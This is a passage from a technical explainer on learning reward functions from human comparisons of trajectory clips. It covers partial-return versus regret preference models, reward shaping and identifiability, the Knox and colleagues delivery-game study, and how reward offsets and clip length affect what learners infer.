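| +*d* | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 2% |

All four rows describe the same task in the sense that the same behaviour is best in each. So we can't use the assumption that people prefer the clip with the greater summed reward to predict their choice between clips A and B until we specify which of these reward functions they are assumed to sum.

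### Shaping with the state value gives regret

One potential has a special status. If Φ is the state value under the best policy, the shaped sum of an undiscounted clip is

$$R + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

which is minus the regret of the clip when chance plays no part. In the corridor the state value is minus the distance, so the third row of the table already shows this case: the shaped sums of 0 and −4 are the regrets of 0 and 4 with the sign reversed.

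Ng, Harada and Russell had singled out the state value as an especially good potential because it makes learning easy. Knox and colleagues work out that each step's reward then becomes the action's optimal advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action in any state scores 0, and worse actions score below 0. An agent with this reward can simply take the action with the highest immediate reward, without planning ahead. In an environment with chance, the shaped sum matches regret only on average, because a particular clip's sum still includes good and bad luck.

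This narrows the disagreement between the two preference models. In a deterministic task, a person who prefers the clip with less regret also prefers the clip with the greater summed reward, if the rewards are shaped by the state value. Partial return is then wrong about such a person only when it uses a different version of the reward, such as −1 per step.

The regret model makes the same prediction whether or not the reward is shaped. Shaping subtracts each state's potential from its value, and these changes cancel the change in the partial return. For example, with a potential of minus the distance, all the state values in the corridor become 0. The regret of clip B is then 0 − (−4 + 0) = 4, as before. *Reward Shaping* states the general rule that shaping does not change the advantage function.

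### When the endpoints cancel

The difference between the regrets of two deterministic clips has three parts:

$$\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A) = (R_A - R_B) + \big[V^*(\text{end}_A) - V^*(\text{end}_B)\big] - \big[V^*(\text{start}_A) - V^*(\text{start}_B)\big]$$

The two preference models agree on a pair of clips whenever the terms for their start and end states cancel. This happens, for example, when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode.

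Clips that share both their first and last states don't have to finish the episode. For example, two four-step clips might both go from distance 5 to distance 3. In one, the agent steps back to 6 before coming forward, and in the other it goes to 3, back to 4, and to 3 again. Both clips have a summed reward of −4 and a regret of 2. If a puddle at distance 6 lowered the reward by 1, the first clip would be worse by exactly 1 under either model. The same cancellation works for any potential, not only the state value, so shaping can't change the comparison. With discounting, the clips must also have the same length, because the potential of the last state is multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of steps.

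Shaping also adds nothing to the summed reward of a clip that ends in the state where it began. It therefore doesn't affect the comparison between two such clips, even if they come from quite different parts of the environment.

Shaping can change the partial-return model's predictions even for complete episodes if they start in different places. A perfect run from distance 5 returns −5 and a perfect run from distance 3 returns −3, so the model predicts that 88% of people prefer the run from 3, although neither agent made a mistake. Shaping with a potential of minus the distance makes both runs return 0, so the model predicts a tie. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves more generally that, in tasks that never end, shaping is certain to preserve the ranking of different distributions of runs if and only if they have the same distribution of starting states. This matters for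 the paper because it proposes scoring a reward function by how well its rankings match a person's, and that score shouldn't depend on shaping.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare whole trajectories instead of segments, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does. The paper labels trajectories by their summed rewards, and cites evidence that regret matches people's judgements of segments better than summed reward does. Its experiments were meant to test whether its method can repair a faulty reward function. With segments, a failure might have come from a faulty preference model rather than from the method.

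### What comparisons can reveal about the reward

So far the reward function has been known, but in practice the learner has to infer it from labels, which may or may not reveal which shaped version a person has in mind. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what different kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function.

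They assume unlimited data, a known environment with finitely many states and actions, a known discount factor below 1, and labels that follow the assumed model perfectly. Their "fragments" are clips of any finite length, and their "trajectories" are infinite runs that start in one of the task's initial states. An episode that ends counts as a run that stays in the terminal state and earns no further reward. Noisy comparisons follow the logistic formula with a known temperature, while in noiseless comparisons the clip with the greater sum is always preferred.

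| Unlimited data | What remains open about the reward | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of transitions that can't occur | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping by potentials that are equal at all initial states, and the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the overall scale, and sometimes much more | Not always |
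| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | At least the overall scale and everything in the second row | Not always |
| Comparisons of gambles over trajectories | Exactly the overall scale and everything in the second row | Yes |

The result for noisy fragments is surprisingly strong. It means that the labels fix the reward of every possible step, with no freedom left for shaping. The proof compares a clip of one step with an empty clip, which contains a single state and no steps, and so sums to 0. If *P* is the probability that the person prefers the step, its reward is

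$$r = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where β is the inverse temperature. In the original corridor, with β = 1, people would prefer a step to an empty clip 27% of the time, and the formula turns 0.27 back into a reward of −1. A learner with such labels could tell the first row of the corridor table from the third.

No one asks labellers to choose between a clip and nothing, and in most datasets all the clips are the same length. When clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the comparisons, so they can't determine that constant either. Skalse and colleagues mention limits on clip length as a question for future work.

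Some shaping cannot be detected from noisy comparisons of complete trajectories. If every episode in the corridor starts at distance 5, a potential of minus the distance adds 5 to the return of every complete run, and the additions cancel in any comparison. If episodes can start at 3 or 5, the additions differ, and the difference can be detected from the labels. The table therefore includes the condition that the potentials be equal at all initial states.

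Noiseless comparisons contain less information because they show which sum is greater but not by how much. For fragments, Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds on what the labels determine. The labels never determine the overall scale of the rewards, but any reward function that fits them must preserve the order of single-step rewards and keep zero rewards at zero. How much more the labels determine depends on the environment. In one example, an agent has two actions that earn 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns exactly as much as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards. In another example, only the first step of a run earns anything, so any positive reward for it gives the same labels.

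For noiseless trajectories, they prove only that the listed changes cannot be detected, and they know of others in some environments. Comparisons of gambles, in which a person chooses between two probability distributions over trajectories, supply the missing information about size. This follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory.

### What an agent can tolerate

An agent doesn't need the exact reward function, only one that makes the same actions optimal. Skalse and colleagues describe precisely which changes have this property in a given environment. Write *r*₂ for the changed reward. There must be a number Ψ(*s*) for each state such that

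$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every action, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Ψ then serves as the new state value. Shaping and rescaling both satisfy the condition, and so do many other changes. For example, someone could raise the cost of a step back in the corridor from 1 to 100 and leave steps forward alone. No potential produces this change, but walking to the goal is still best. The converse proved by Ng, Harada and Russell doesn't contradict this, because it concerns changes that are safe without further knowledge of the environment.

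Noisy comparisons leave some uncertainty about the reward function, but it doesn't change which actions are best, at least in the states the agent can reach. With noiseless comparisons, the remaining uncertainty can be large enough to leave the best action undetermined. According to Skalse and colleagues, this problem arises in environments where outcomes depend on chance, because the best action there depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

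Knox and colleagues show that even when nothing in the environment is random, noiseless labels can fail to identify the best behaviour if all clips have the same length. Suppose an agent can leave a garden through a hedge in one step with reward −10, or walk round the hedge in two steps with equal rewards. If each walking step has reward −4, the walk totals −8 and is the better choice. If each has reward −6, the walk totals −12 and the hedge is better. But when the clips are single steps, a walking step beats the hedge in both cases, so the labels are identical. If clips could differ in length, a noiseless judge could compare the whole walk with the hedge, and the label would show which is better.

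If people's choices are noisy, comparisons of single steps can in principle distinguish these two cases. People would choose the ordinary step 99.8% of the time if its reward is −4 and 98.2% if it is −6. But these rates differ by about one or two answers in a hundred, and the difference helps only if people's mistakes follow the logistic curve. Skalse and colleagues stress that their positive results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

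Knox and colleagues prove that the partial-return model is not identifiable, while Skalse and colleagues prove that its comparisons can determine the reward completely. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Skalse and colleagues include clips of all lengths, even empty ones, and give the learner the discount factor. In Knox and colleagues' identifiability test, all clips have one fixed length and the learner may not know the discount factor. This stricter test is more relevant to datasets of short clips of equal length. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' approach to tasks with several goals. It first identifies which rewards would produce the same comparisons, then examines what a learner can still guarantee.

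### When sensitivity to shaping does harm

The partial-return model's sensitivity to shaping can look like a defect, because it makes distinctions that don't matter to the agent. For a learner, though, it only means that the labels carry more information than the agent needs. If people pick clip A 98% of the time, the fit makes a step forward worth 2 more than a step back. If they pick it half the time, the fit makes the two steps equal. Either difference is compatible with the right policy, and the learner never has to know which version of the reward people had in mind. (The labels still leave a constant open, as above.)

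Fixing the version of the reward function in advance adds an assumption about what people care about. A programmer probably writes −1 per step because it is simple, but anyone who then uses partial return to predict people's choices is also assuming that people don't care whether the agent is approaching the goal. When people's choices disagree with the sums of a given reward function, they may be using something other than a sum, or they may be adding up a shaped version of the same reward. A test on −1 per step can't distinguish these explanations. Tests of regret avoid this problem because regret's predictions are the same for every version.

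People's judgements may also change the reward in a way that isn't shaping. In the racing game Enduro, contractors seem to have rewarded a car for catching up with its rivals. If they penalised dropping back by the same amount, their labels added a potential, and the agent had nothing to gain by alternately dropping back and catching up. If they noticed catching up more than dropping back, they recreated the kind of reward that led an agent to ride the bicycle in circles.

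Alternatively, people may pay attention to where a clip ends but not to where it began. *SP3O* notes that people could prefer one of two clips with equal sums because of the value of its last state and action. For example, clip B retreats from 3 to 5, and another clip with the same sum advances from 9 to 7. Someone who adds only the value of the last state to the sum scores them −7 and −9 and prefers the retreat. Shaping can't reproduce this judgement in general, because it always subtracts the potential of the first state when it adds that of the last. A learner that assumes partial return would tend to explain such choices by rewarding the agent for being near the goal, when it should reward getting nearer.

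Discounting causes a subtler mismatch. Christiano and colleagues fitted rewards using undiscounted sums, then trained agents that discount. Suppose people's labels lead the learned reward to include an undiscounted potential term, Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), at each step. If the agent gains 1 in potential now and loses it a hundred steps later, the gain and loss cancel in an undiscounted sum. But an agent with γ = 0.99 counts the later loss as only 0.37, for a net gain of 0.63. That can be enough to make the agent go down a dead end to get closer to a goal.

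## The delivery game: fifty people compare clips

To test the assumption on people, researchers need to know which rewards those people have in mind. So in their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards of a simple game and then asked them to compare clips from it.

### The game and the players

A van drives around a town of 10 × 10 squares, moving one square up, down, left or right at a time. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the episode. Any other move gives −1 on white road and −2 on brick. Some squares also have a coin, which adds 1 to the reward, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, and at best they cancel the road's penalty. A van that tries to enter a house or leave the map stays where it is and still gets the road's penalty. Nothing in the game depends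 on chance, and from every square the best plan ends at the destination.

Knox and colleagues wanted a game in which people would easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. This makes the game a fairly demanding test of their own regret model, which assumes that people can tell the best moves from the rest.

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The instructions avoided the words "reward" and "return", gave all amounts in dollars, and set the goal of making as much money as possible for the van. People practised on small maps that each taught one or two rules, then played two rounds on the map used for the test. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They could answer left, right, same or can't tell, and the researchers discarded the "can't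 tell" answers.

They also discarded most of the participants. Of 143 people, 58 scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 at least once preferred a clip in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it doesn't. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 comparisons of 1,245 different pairs of clips. The sheep rule probably doesn't favour either preference model, because a collision greatly lowers the summed reward and greatly raises the regret. But the results describe people who understood the game and paid attention, and many paid labellers may not do either.

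The choice of clips matters more. Three-move clips on this map can form nearly 30 million pairs. The researchers sampled pairs with a wide range of differences in summed reward and in state value, and deliberately included many on which partial return and regret favour different clips. This first sample accounts for 1,437 of the comparisons. They collected the rest later, solely to help the partial-return model learn.

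### Choices when the difference in sums is fixed

Suppose two clips start on the same square, five moves from the destination. In clip A, the van gets three moves closer by crossing two white squares and a brick one, for a sum of −4. In clip B, it drives three moves away on white road, for a sum of −3. The partial-return model favours B because its sum is 1 greater. But A ends two moves from the destination, while B ends eight moves away. If the rest of the road is white, A's last state is worth 6 more than B's.

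Knox and colleagues grouped pairs of clips that had the same difference in summed reward, such as −1. The partial-return model gives every pair in a group the same odds. The researchers then checked whether people's choices varied with the change in state value from the start of each clip to its end.

The choices did vary with the change in state value. For differences of −1 and −2, the Spearman correlation between the two was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). This measure compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, and partial return predicts about 0. Only these two groups had more than 30 comparisons and included pairs on both sides of the point where the regret model's predicted preference switches from one clip to the other.

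A correlation of 0.3 is modest, as one would expect with single answers from many people. Still, this is the experiment's cleanest evidence against partial return as a full description of how people choose, because it doesn't depend on the logistic curve or on any estimate of how noisy people's choices are.

### How well each model predicts the answers

The researchers next measured how well each model predicted answers that it hadn't been fitted to. They split the comparisons into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Partial return and regret each had one number to fit, the scale of the rewards. A third model had three numbers to fit, because it gave each clip the score

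$$w_{\text{start}}\,V^*(s_{\text{start}}) + w_{\text{sum}}\,R + w_{\text{end}}\,V^*(s_{\text{end}})$$

and put the difference between two scores through the usual logistic curve. Partial return and regret are both special cases of this model.

| Model | Weights (start, sum, end) | Test loss | Average probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0, 1, 0 | 0.620 | 54% |
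| Regret | −1, 1, 1 | 0.573 | 56% |
| Free weighting | −0.53, 1.0, 0.94 | 0.548 | 58% |

The last column converts the loss back into a probability, as a geometric mean. None of the models predicts individual answers well, partly because every "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss under any model. The researchers also picked many pairs because the models disagree on them, which makes the answers harder to predict. Because of this selection, the losses don't show how large the gap between partial return and regret would be on unselected clips.

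Partial return improves on guessing half as much as the free weighting does, and regret improves on it about five sixths as much. Knox and colleagues also added to each model a chance that a person answers at random, as Christiano and colleagues had done with a fixed rate of 10%. To the surprise of Knox and colleagues, this didn't improve any of the three losses.

### What the weights mean

The table scales the weights so that the largest is 1. The fitted values were −0.18 for the start, 0.34 for the sum and 0.32 for the end. If two clips are otherwise equal, an extra dollar in one clip's sum raises the chance that people choose it from 50% to 58%. An extra dollar in the value of its last state has almost the same effect. An extra dollar in the value of its first state lowers the chance to about 46%, because the van started from a better position but did no better.

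In the example above, clip A loses 0.34 for its lower sum and gains 6 × 0.32 = 1.92 for its better last state. Its net advantage is 1.58, so about 83% of people would choose A despite its lower sum.

People did take the summed reward into account, and they gave it the most weight of the three factors. The partial-return model is wrong because it leaves out the other two. The regret model includes them but gives the start about twice the weight that people gave it.

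A model that leaves out the start would have weights of 0, 1 and 1. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy call this score the bootstrapped return, which is the sum plus an estimate of what the last state is worth. The fitted weight for the start is about halfway between this model's weight and regret's, so people gave the van only partial credit for getting out of a bad position.

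The difference matters when clips start far apart. Suppose the same weights apply in the corridor where every step has a reward of −1. People would prefer an advance from 9 steps from the goal to 7 over a retreat from 3 to 5 with probability 61%. But if the advance went from 15 to 13, they would prefer the retreat with probability 60%, because it ends much closer to the goal. Judged by regret, the advance is better in both cases.

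If people added up a reward shaped by the state value, or by any fixed fraction of it, the start and end weights would be opposite in sign and equal in size. The fitted weights, −0.53 and 0.94, are opposite in sign but differ in size. Shaping by some other potential is still possible, and the weights are averages over fifty people who may have judged in different ways. Random errors in judging how good the first square was could also explain the low start weight, since they would pull it towards zero.

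### Training on the labels

To test whether better predictions of people's choices lead to better agents, Knox and colleagues split the comparisons into training sets of equal size, and repeated this for several sizes. They learned a reward function from each set with each preference model, then found the best policy for each learned reward function. They scored the policies by the game's true rewards, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

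With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model's policies earned slightly more in all but three of these training sets. With about 90, 36 or 18 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference in earnings was statistically significant at 90 and 36 comparisons, but not at 18 (p = 0.076).

The researchers also tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same prices. The two models did about equally well with the smallest training sets and some of the largest. The regret model did better at the other sizes. With about 90 or 360 comparisons, the partial-return model fell short of near-optimal performance roughly twice as often.

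In this game, assuming partial return mainly increased the number of labels needed and did less harm to final performance, provided that the data included clips that end early. But the reward was easy to learn because it consisted of only six numbers, one for each feature of the game, whereas the networks that Christiano and colleagues trained had to learn a reward from screen images.

Unlike the partial-return learner, the regret learner used precomputed policies to estimate state values quickly. The researchers computed these policies for 70 randomly generated reward functions and removed any that were also optimal for the true rewards, so that the learner wasn't given a solution. The method still requires knowing how the game works, and it took more computing time.

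The free weighting predicted people's choices best, but the regret model matched or beat it at training a good driver from those people's labels, at every size of training set. The same was true of a model that added the last state's value to the summed reward and ignored the start state.

### Moving people towards the sum

If people don't naturally choose by the sum, it may be possible to teach them to. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some people each clip's sum or regret while they were choosing, trained others to calculate one of these and judge by it, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the strict version of each rule, in a control group and in a group steered towards that rule.

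| What the researchers changed | People per group | Agreement with the greater sum | Agreement with the lower regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the number beside each clip | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people in the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

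All four methods moved people towards partial return by a statistically significant amount. Even asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" added ten percentage points. The regret training didn't carry over to a new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. But when people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who had learned to judge by the sum averaged 4.2 in the original game, while those who had learned the regret rule averaged 6.3.

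Contractors in the 2017 experiments were told to judge only what they saw. This was similar to asking them about immediate outcomes, so it probably brought their labels closer to the sum. In the delivery game, though, about a third of the choices still disagreed with the sum after the wording changed, and the change in state value still visibly affected people's answers.

### How far the result carries

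The control groups in the last three rows of the table are a useful check on the 2022 result. The researchers recruited new people through a different website, Prolific. During practice, these people saw only the running score, which if anything should have encouraged them to think in sums. The researchers asked them the neutral question and drew most of the clips at random instead of picking pairs for which the models predict different choices. In all three groups, regret matched more of the choices than the sum did, by 13 to 15 percentage points. One of the groups judged a different game, with a spaceship and different prices.

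The groups were small, at nine or ten people each, and mostly the same team ran the study. Both clips in a pair also started from the same square, so the value of the start cancels and the comparison shows only that people look at where a clip ends. It can't confirm the weight of −0.53 for the start, which comes from the 2022 data.

Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model and ran the experiment that favours it, but they published their data and code and collected extra comparisons to give partial return a better chance. The task is a more serious limitation. People compared clips using prices they had just learned, so the experiment shows how they use a known reward function, not how they judge a backflip or a style of driving. They had also just played the game to earn as much as possible by the end, which may have led them to think ahead.

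The clips were also only three moves long. Unless the episode ends, a van can gain or lose only a few dollars in that time, so the squares where it starts and stops can easily matter as much as the sum. Longer clips contain more of the consequences, but the Atari clips in the 2017 experiments also covered only a small part of an episode.

A study of driving videos supports the idea that people consider what might happen after a clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a simulated car driving well, showed a second group the same car drifting across lanes and crashing, and showed a third group no introductory video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally along the same path, faster in one and more cautiously in the other. The analysis covered 138 people, 46 from each group, and used only the answers they were extremely confident about.

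People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. If people add up fixed rewards within the clips, an earlier video should make no difference. A defender of partial return could answer that watching a crash makes people care more about safety, which changes the rewards but not how people combine them. Knox also co-authored this study.

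Evidence from an unconnected team is much thinner. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, had five volunteers compare clips of simulated robots, with each clip's true summed reward displayed above it to help with close calls. They describe comparisons in which most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower sum, because a robot can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often this happened. Their explanation also differs from the one that fits the delivery game. The volunteers may have disliked how the robot moved without considering where the clip ended, and a different reward function could represent that dislike.

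## A task that can end early: reward offsets and clip length

In the corridor, where every step has a reward of −1, the best policy is to walk straight to the goal, which ends the episode. If a designer adds 2 to every reward, each step earns +1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal and keep walking forever. Someone who chooses by summed reward would give the same answers under both reward functions, as long as the two clips in each pair are equally long. A learner therefore can't infer from those answers whether the agent should seek the goal or avoid it.

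The constant cancels because both clips contain it equally often. If every reward rises by *c*, each clip of *n* steps gains *cn*:

$$(R_A + cn) - (R_B + cn) = R_A - R_B$$

Discounting shrinks the gain, but by the same amount in both clips, so it still cancels.

The offset leaves every choice probability unchanged, so neither more labels nor noisier ones would help. Knox and colleagues use this to show that partial return is not identifiable in variable-horizon tasks, where episodes from the same state can end after different numbers of steps. If all episodes from a state last equally long, the offset is harmless because it adds the same amount to every policy's return.

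Adding a constant to every reward also doesn't change which policies are optimal in a discounted task that never ends, because it is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state. In a task with an end, the terminal state must have a potential of zero, so a constant offset is no longer potential-based shaping.

In the delivery game, an offset of only 1.1 is enough that the van's best choice is to turn away from its destination, even from the next square. The offset changes the reward for a move on white road from −1 to 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.999, driving around for ever is then worth 100, while entering the destination from the next square is worth 50 + 1.1 = 51.1. A negative offset pushes the van to end the task quickly, even by hitting a sheep. With an offset of −10, hitting a sheep on the next square gives a return of −60, while driving to a destination eleven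 moves away gives −70.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem to two tasks with three states each. The agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps, or end the episode early by moving to the third. Every step has a reward of +1 in one task, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the other, so it should leave. A scripted teacher that compares equally long clips finds a tie every time in both tasks. Over 15 runs, an implementation of the 2017 method sometimes matched an expert and sometimes did no better than random behaviour. Freire and colleagues explain that the learned reward never changed from its random starting values, so chance decided whether the agent stayed or left.

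### Usual remedies and what they assume

Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks. In the standard versions of their robot tasks, an episode stops when, for example, the robot falls over. They let the episode continue and replaced the stop with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that an episode had ended, which made the game one continuous episode. In every game except Pong, their scripted teacher counted a penalty where an episode would have ended.

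They did this to keep the endings from revealing the goal, and didn't mention the offset as a reason. If a robot's episodes end whenever it falls, any positive reward per step will teach it to stay upright, whatever people prefer. *imitation* (2022), a paper on the software library of that name, warns that variable-horizon tasks, whose episodes can differ in length, have confounded earlier evaluations for this reason. The library's documentation says an algorithm can solve two popular test tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole, by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward". By default, the library stops with an error if someone tries to learn from preferences in a variable-horizon task.

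Comparisons of equally long clips often contain no information about whether rewards should be positive or negative. Rewards that are always positive favour survival, and rewards that are always negative favour a quick end, so an algorithm may look good because its outputs happen to have the right sign. Freire and colleagues saw this with GAIL, a method that learns from demonstrations. Two implementations matched the expert when the agent should stay but did worse than random when it should leave, and another implementation did the reverse.

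If all episodes are equally long, an offset does no harm, but someone has to decide what happens after the old ending. In the corridor, the agent could stand at the goal for the remaining steps with a reward of 0. The learner then needs clips of an agent standing there to learn that standing is better than walking. For a robot that falls, the size of the penalty becomes part of the goal. Training is also usually slower without early endings, which cut out steps whose outcome is already settled, according to the library's documentation.

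Christiano and colleagues also normalised the learned rewards to a mean of zero, because the comparisons did not determine the rewards' offset. When episodes have equal length, this shift doesn't change which behaviour is best. In a variable-horizon task, it gives every better-than-average step a positive reward, so the agent can gain by repeating such steps. If a van spends half its moves on white road at −1 and half on brick at −2, normalising changes the rewards to +0.5 and −0.5, before any change of scale, and the van gains by circling on white road forever. In the corridor, where every step has the same reward, normalising sets all rewards to 0, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

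Other researchers have used regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss to discourage large numbers. If the penalty applies to the squares of the rewards, it is smallest when the offset makes their average zero, so this penalty has the same bias as normalising.

Knox and colleagues also list bounded outputs, which they attribute to Lee, Smith and Abbeel's *PEBBLE* (2021). The tanh function squeezes each reward into the range from −1 to 1. This limits the offset but doesn't determine it. For example, rewards between −0.2 and 0.1 could all rise by 0.9 or fall by 0.8 and stay within that range. The offset then depends largely on the network's outputs at the start of training, which for most networks are near zero.

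Knox and colleagues complain that the papers using these methods don't discuss their assumptions about the task. They make the same complaint about fixing episode length, which they regard as a common practice that nobody had justified as a solution to the offset problem.

### Clips that end early in the delivery game

As a remedy, Knox and colleagues propose treating a finished episode as if it continued in a state that the agent can't leave, where every step has a reward of 0. The dataset must then include some clips in which the episode ends before the clip's last step.

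For example, one van reaches the destination on the first move of a three-step clip, and another reaches it on the third move after two moves on white road. The early arrival sums to 50 + 0 + 0 = 50 and the late one to −1 − 1 + 50 = 48. If each reward up to and including arrival were 3 higher, the early arrival would sum to 53 + 0 + 0 = 53 and the late one to 2 + 2 + 53 = 57. The offset reverses the predicted choice, so people's answers can reveal it.

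They arrived at this remedy after an earlier attempt failed. In the first 1,437 human comparisons, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. The partial-return model used these labels to learn a reward whose best policy had a normalised return of −12.7, where random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. The regret model got 0.999 from the same labels. They scored policies with a discount factor of 0.999, at which a van that drives on white road forever loses about 1,000, so endless driving would explain a result so far below random.

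The researchers then collected more comparisons. They took clips in which the van finished an episode, cut one or two moves from the beginning, and added the same number of empty steps at the end. They paired each new clip with its original. They also added pairs in which one van finished and the other was still driving after three moves.

With all the data, the partial-return model learned to drive almost perfectly. When the researchers removed only the pairs with early endings, its score fell back to −12.7, so the other new pairs were not enough for it to drive well. The regret model's score stayed at 0.999.

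The regret model does not need early endings because regret depends on which actions are best. An offset that makes an agent avoid the goal also makes steps towards the goal count as mistakes, which changes the predicted choices. In another test on 100 simulated maps, where each model learned from labels it had generated itself, leaving out early endings again hurt only the partial-return model.

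The learner that collapsed to −12.7 had no normalisation and no fixed episode length, and the data that repaired it made up about a fifth of the final dataset. The collapse therefore doesn't mean that most systems built on partial return are close to failing. But the original labels came from attentive people who knew the rewards, and more comparisons of the same kind would have left the same gap.

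Setting the reward after termination to zero is also an assumption about people, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. A labeller might think that finishing early frees the van for other work. If she values each spare step at 2, she sees the early arrival above as worth 54, which is 6 more than the late one. The learner attributes that gap to the late arrival's two extra moves, so it infers a penalty of 3 per move instead of the game's 1. The larger penalty would be right only if the van had another delivery waiting.

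Two choices in the 2017 experiments together come close to the rule that Knox and colleagues later spelled out. Contractors were told to treat play after the agent's death as average, and normalising gave average play a reward of about zero.

### Clips of unequal length

Comparing clips of different lengths can also reveal the offset, even if no episode ends, because a constant added at every step adds more to the longer clip. For the same reason, a wrong offset can outweigh the other differences in reward. With an offset of 0.5 per step, a clip that is ten steps longer gains 5 in summed reward, which multiplies the odds in its favour by *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. If the clips would otherwise tie, the model predicts that people choose the longer one 99.3% of the time.

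This sensitivity is useful if people's preferences depend on length in the same way as the task's reward. In the corridor, a ten-step run to the goal should be preferred to a twenty-step run, because its summed reward is −10 rather than −20. But people may judge how well an agent is doing from moment to moment. If they are indifferent between ten steps of good driving and twenty steps of equally good driving, the fitted reward for each of those steps must be zero. The way people judge length then sets the offset, which determines whether the agent is rewarded for finishing.

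The most common solution is to make all clips the same length. *UBP2* (2026), which aims to learn from fewer comparisons, and *PrefMoE* (2026), which combines several reward models, define their preference models over equally long segments. Knox and colleagues also assume equal lengths. When researchers cut clips from longer recordings, they lose only information about the reward offset by making the lengths equal. Cropping a clip after someone has judged it is riskier, because the removed part may be the reason for their choice.

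Another option is to average the rewards in each clip instead of summing them. The 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues used averages of this kind, so its scores didn't grow with length. Averaging keeps the factor of 148 out of the fit, but an offset then raises every average equally and cancels again. The ten-step and twenty-step runs to the goal both average −1, so a preference model based on averages predicts no preference for the faster one.

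Knox and colleagues pad a short clip with zeros, which keeps the information about the offset. This makes sense when the clip is short because the episode ended. If only the recording stopped, padding with zeros means assuming that nothing good or bad happened next.

The question doesn't arise with language models, for a different reason. Knox and colleagues point out that in the best-known systems a clip is a single step. The reward model gives one score to a whole answer, so a longer answer doesn't add more terms to the sum. Length can affect the score only if the network has learned to respond to it.

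### How length changes the predictions

Clip length affects the partial-return model's confidence even when both clips are equally long. In the table, one clip's reward is 0.1 higher than the other's at every step. The last column includes the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

| Steps in each clip | Difference in sums | Predicted share choosing the better clip | With 10% random answers |
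|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 52% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 82% | 79% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 92% | 88% |
| 50 | 5 | 99% | 94% |
| 60 | 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

The robot clips in the 2017 experiments all lasted 1.5 seconds, which was 15 steps in some tasks and 60 in others. Viewers see the same length of movement in both cases, so smaller simulator steps shouldn't make their choices more reliable. Within one task this causes no trouble, since the learner can shrink all the rewards until its predictions match how often people err.

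Fitting one reward function to clips of several lengths causes trouble. If people choose the better clip 92% of the time at both 25 and 50 steps, rewards that fit the 25-step clips will predict a rate above 92% for the 50-step clips. To correct this, the noise setting α would have to halve each time the length doubles, but the usual formula has a single α for all comparisons.

A steady advantage is an extreme case. If the difference in reward at each step varies in sign and is unrelated to those at other steps, the differences partly cancel, and the typical gap between the sums grows with the square root of the clip length. With differences of about 0.1 per step, the typical gap after 25 steps is 0.5, which gives a 62% probability of preferring the clip with the greater sum. The right correction for length therefore depends on how behaviour varies within a clip as well as on the number of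 steps.

### Which length teaches most

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames as from clips. This is because a label on a clip carries information about more steps. Human confusion can't explain the result, since a scripted teacher gave the labels in the single-frame test. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

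In Atari games, longer clips also produce fewer ties. Points are rare in some games, so two short clips often both sum to zero, and the scripted teacher labels them equal. Christiano and colleagues report that ties never made up a large majority of their data, because they compared clips rather than individual states.

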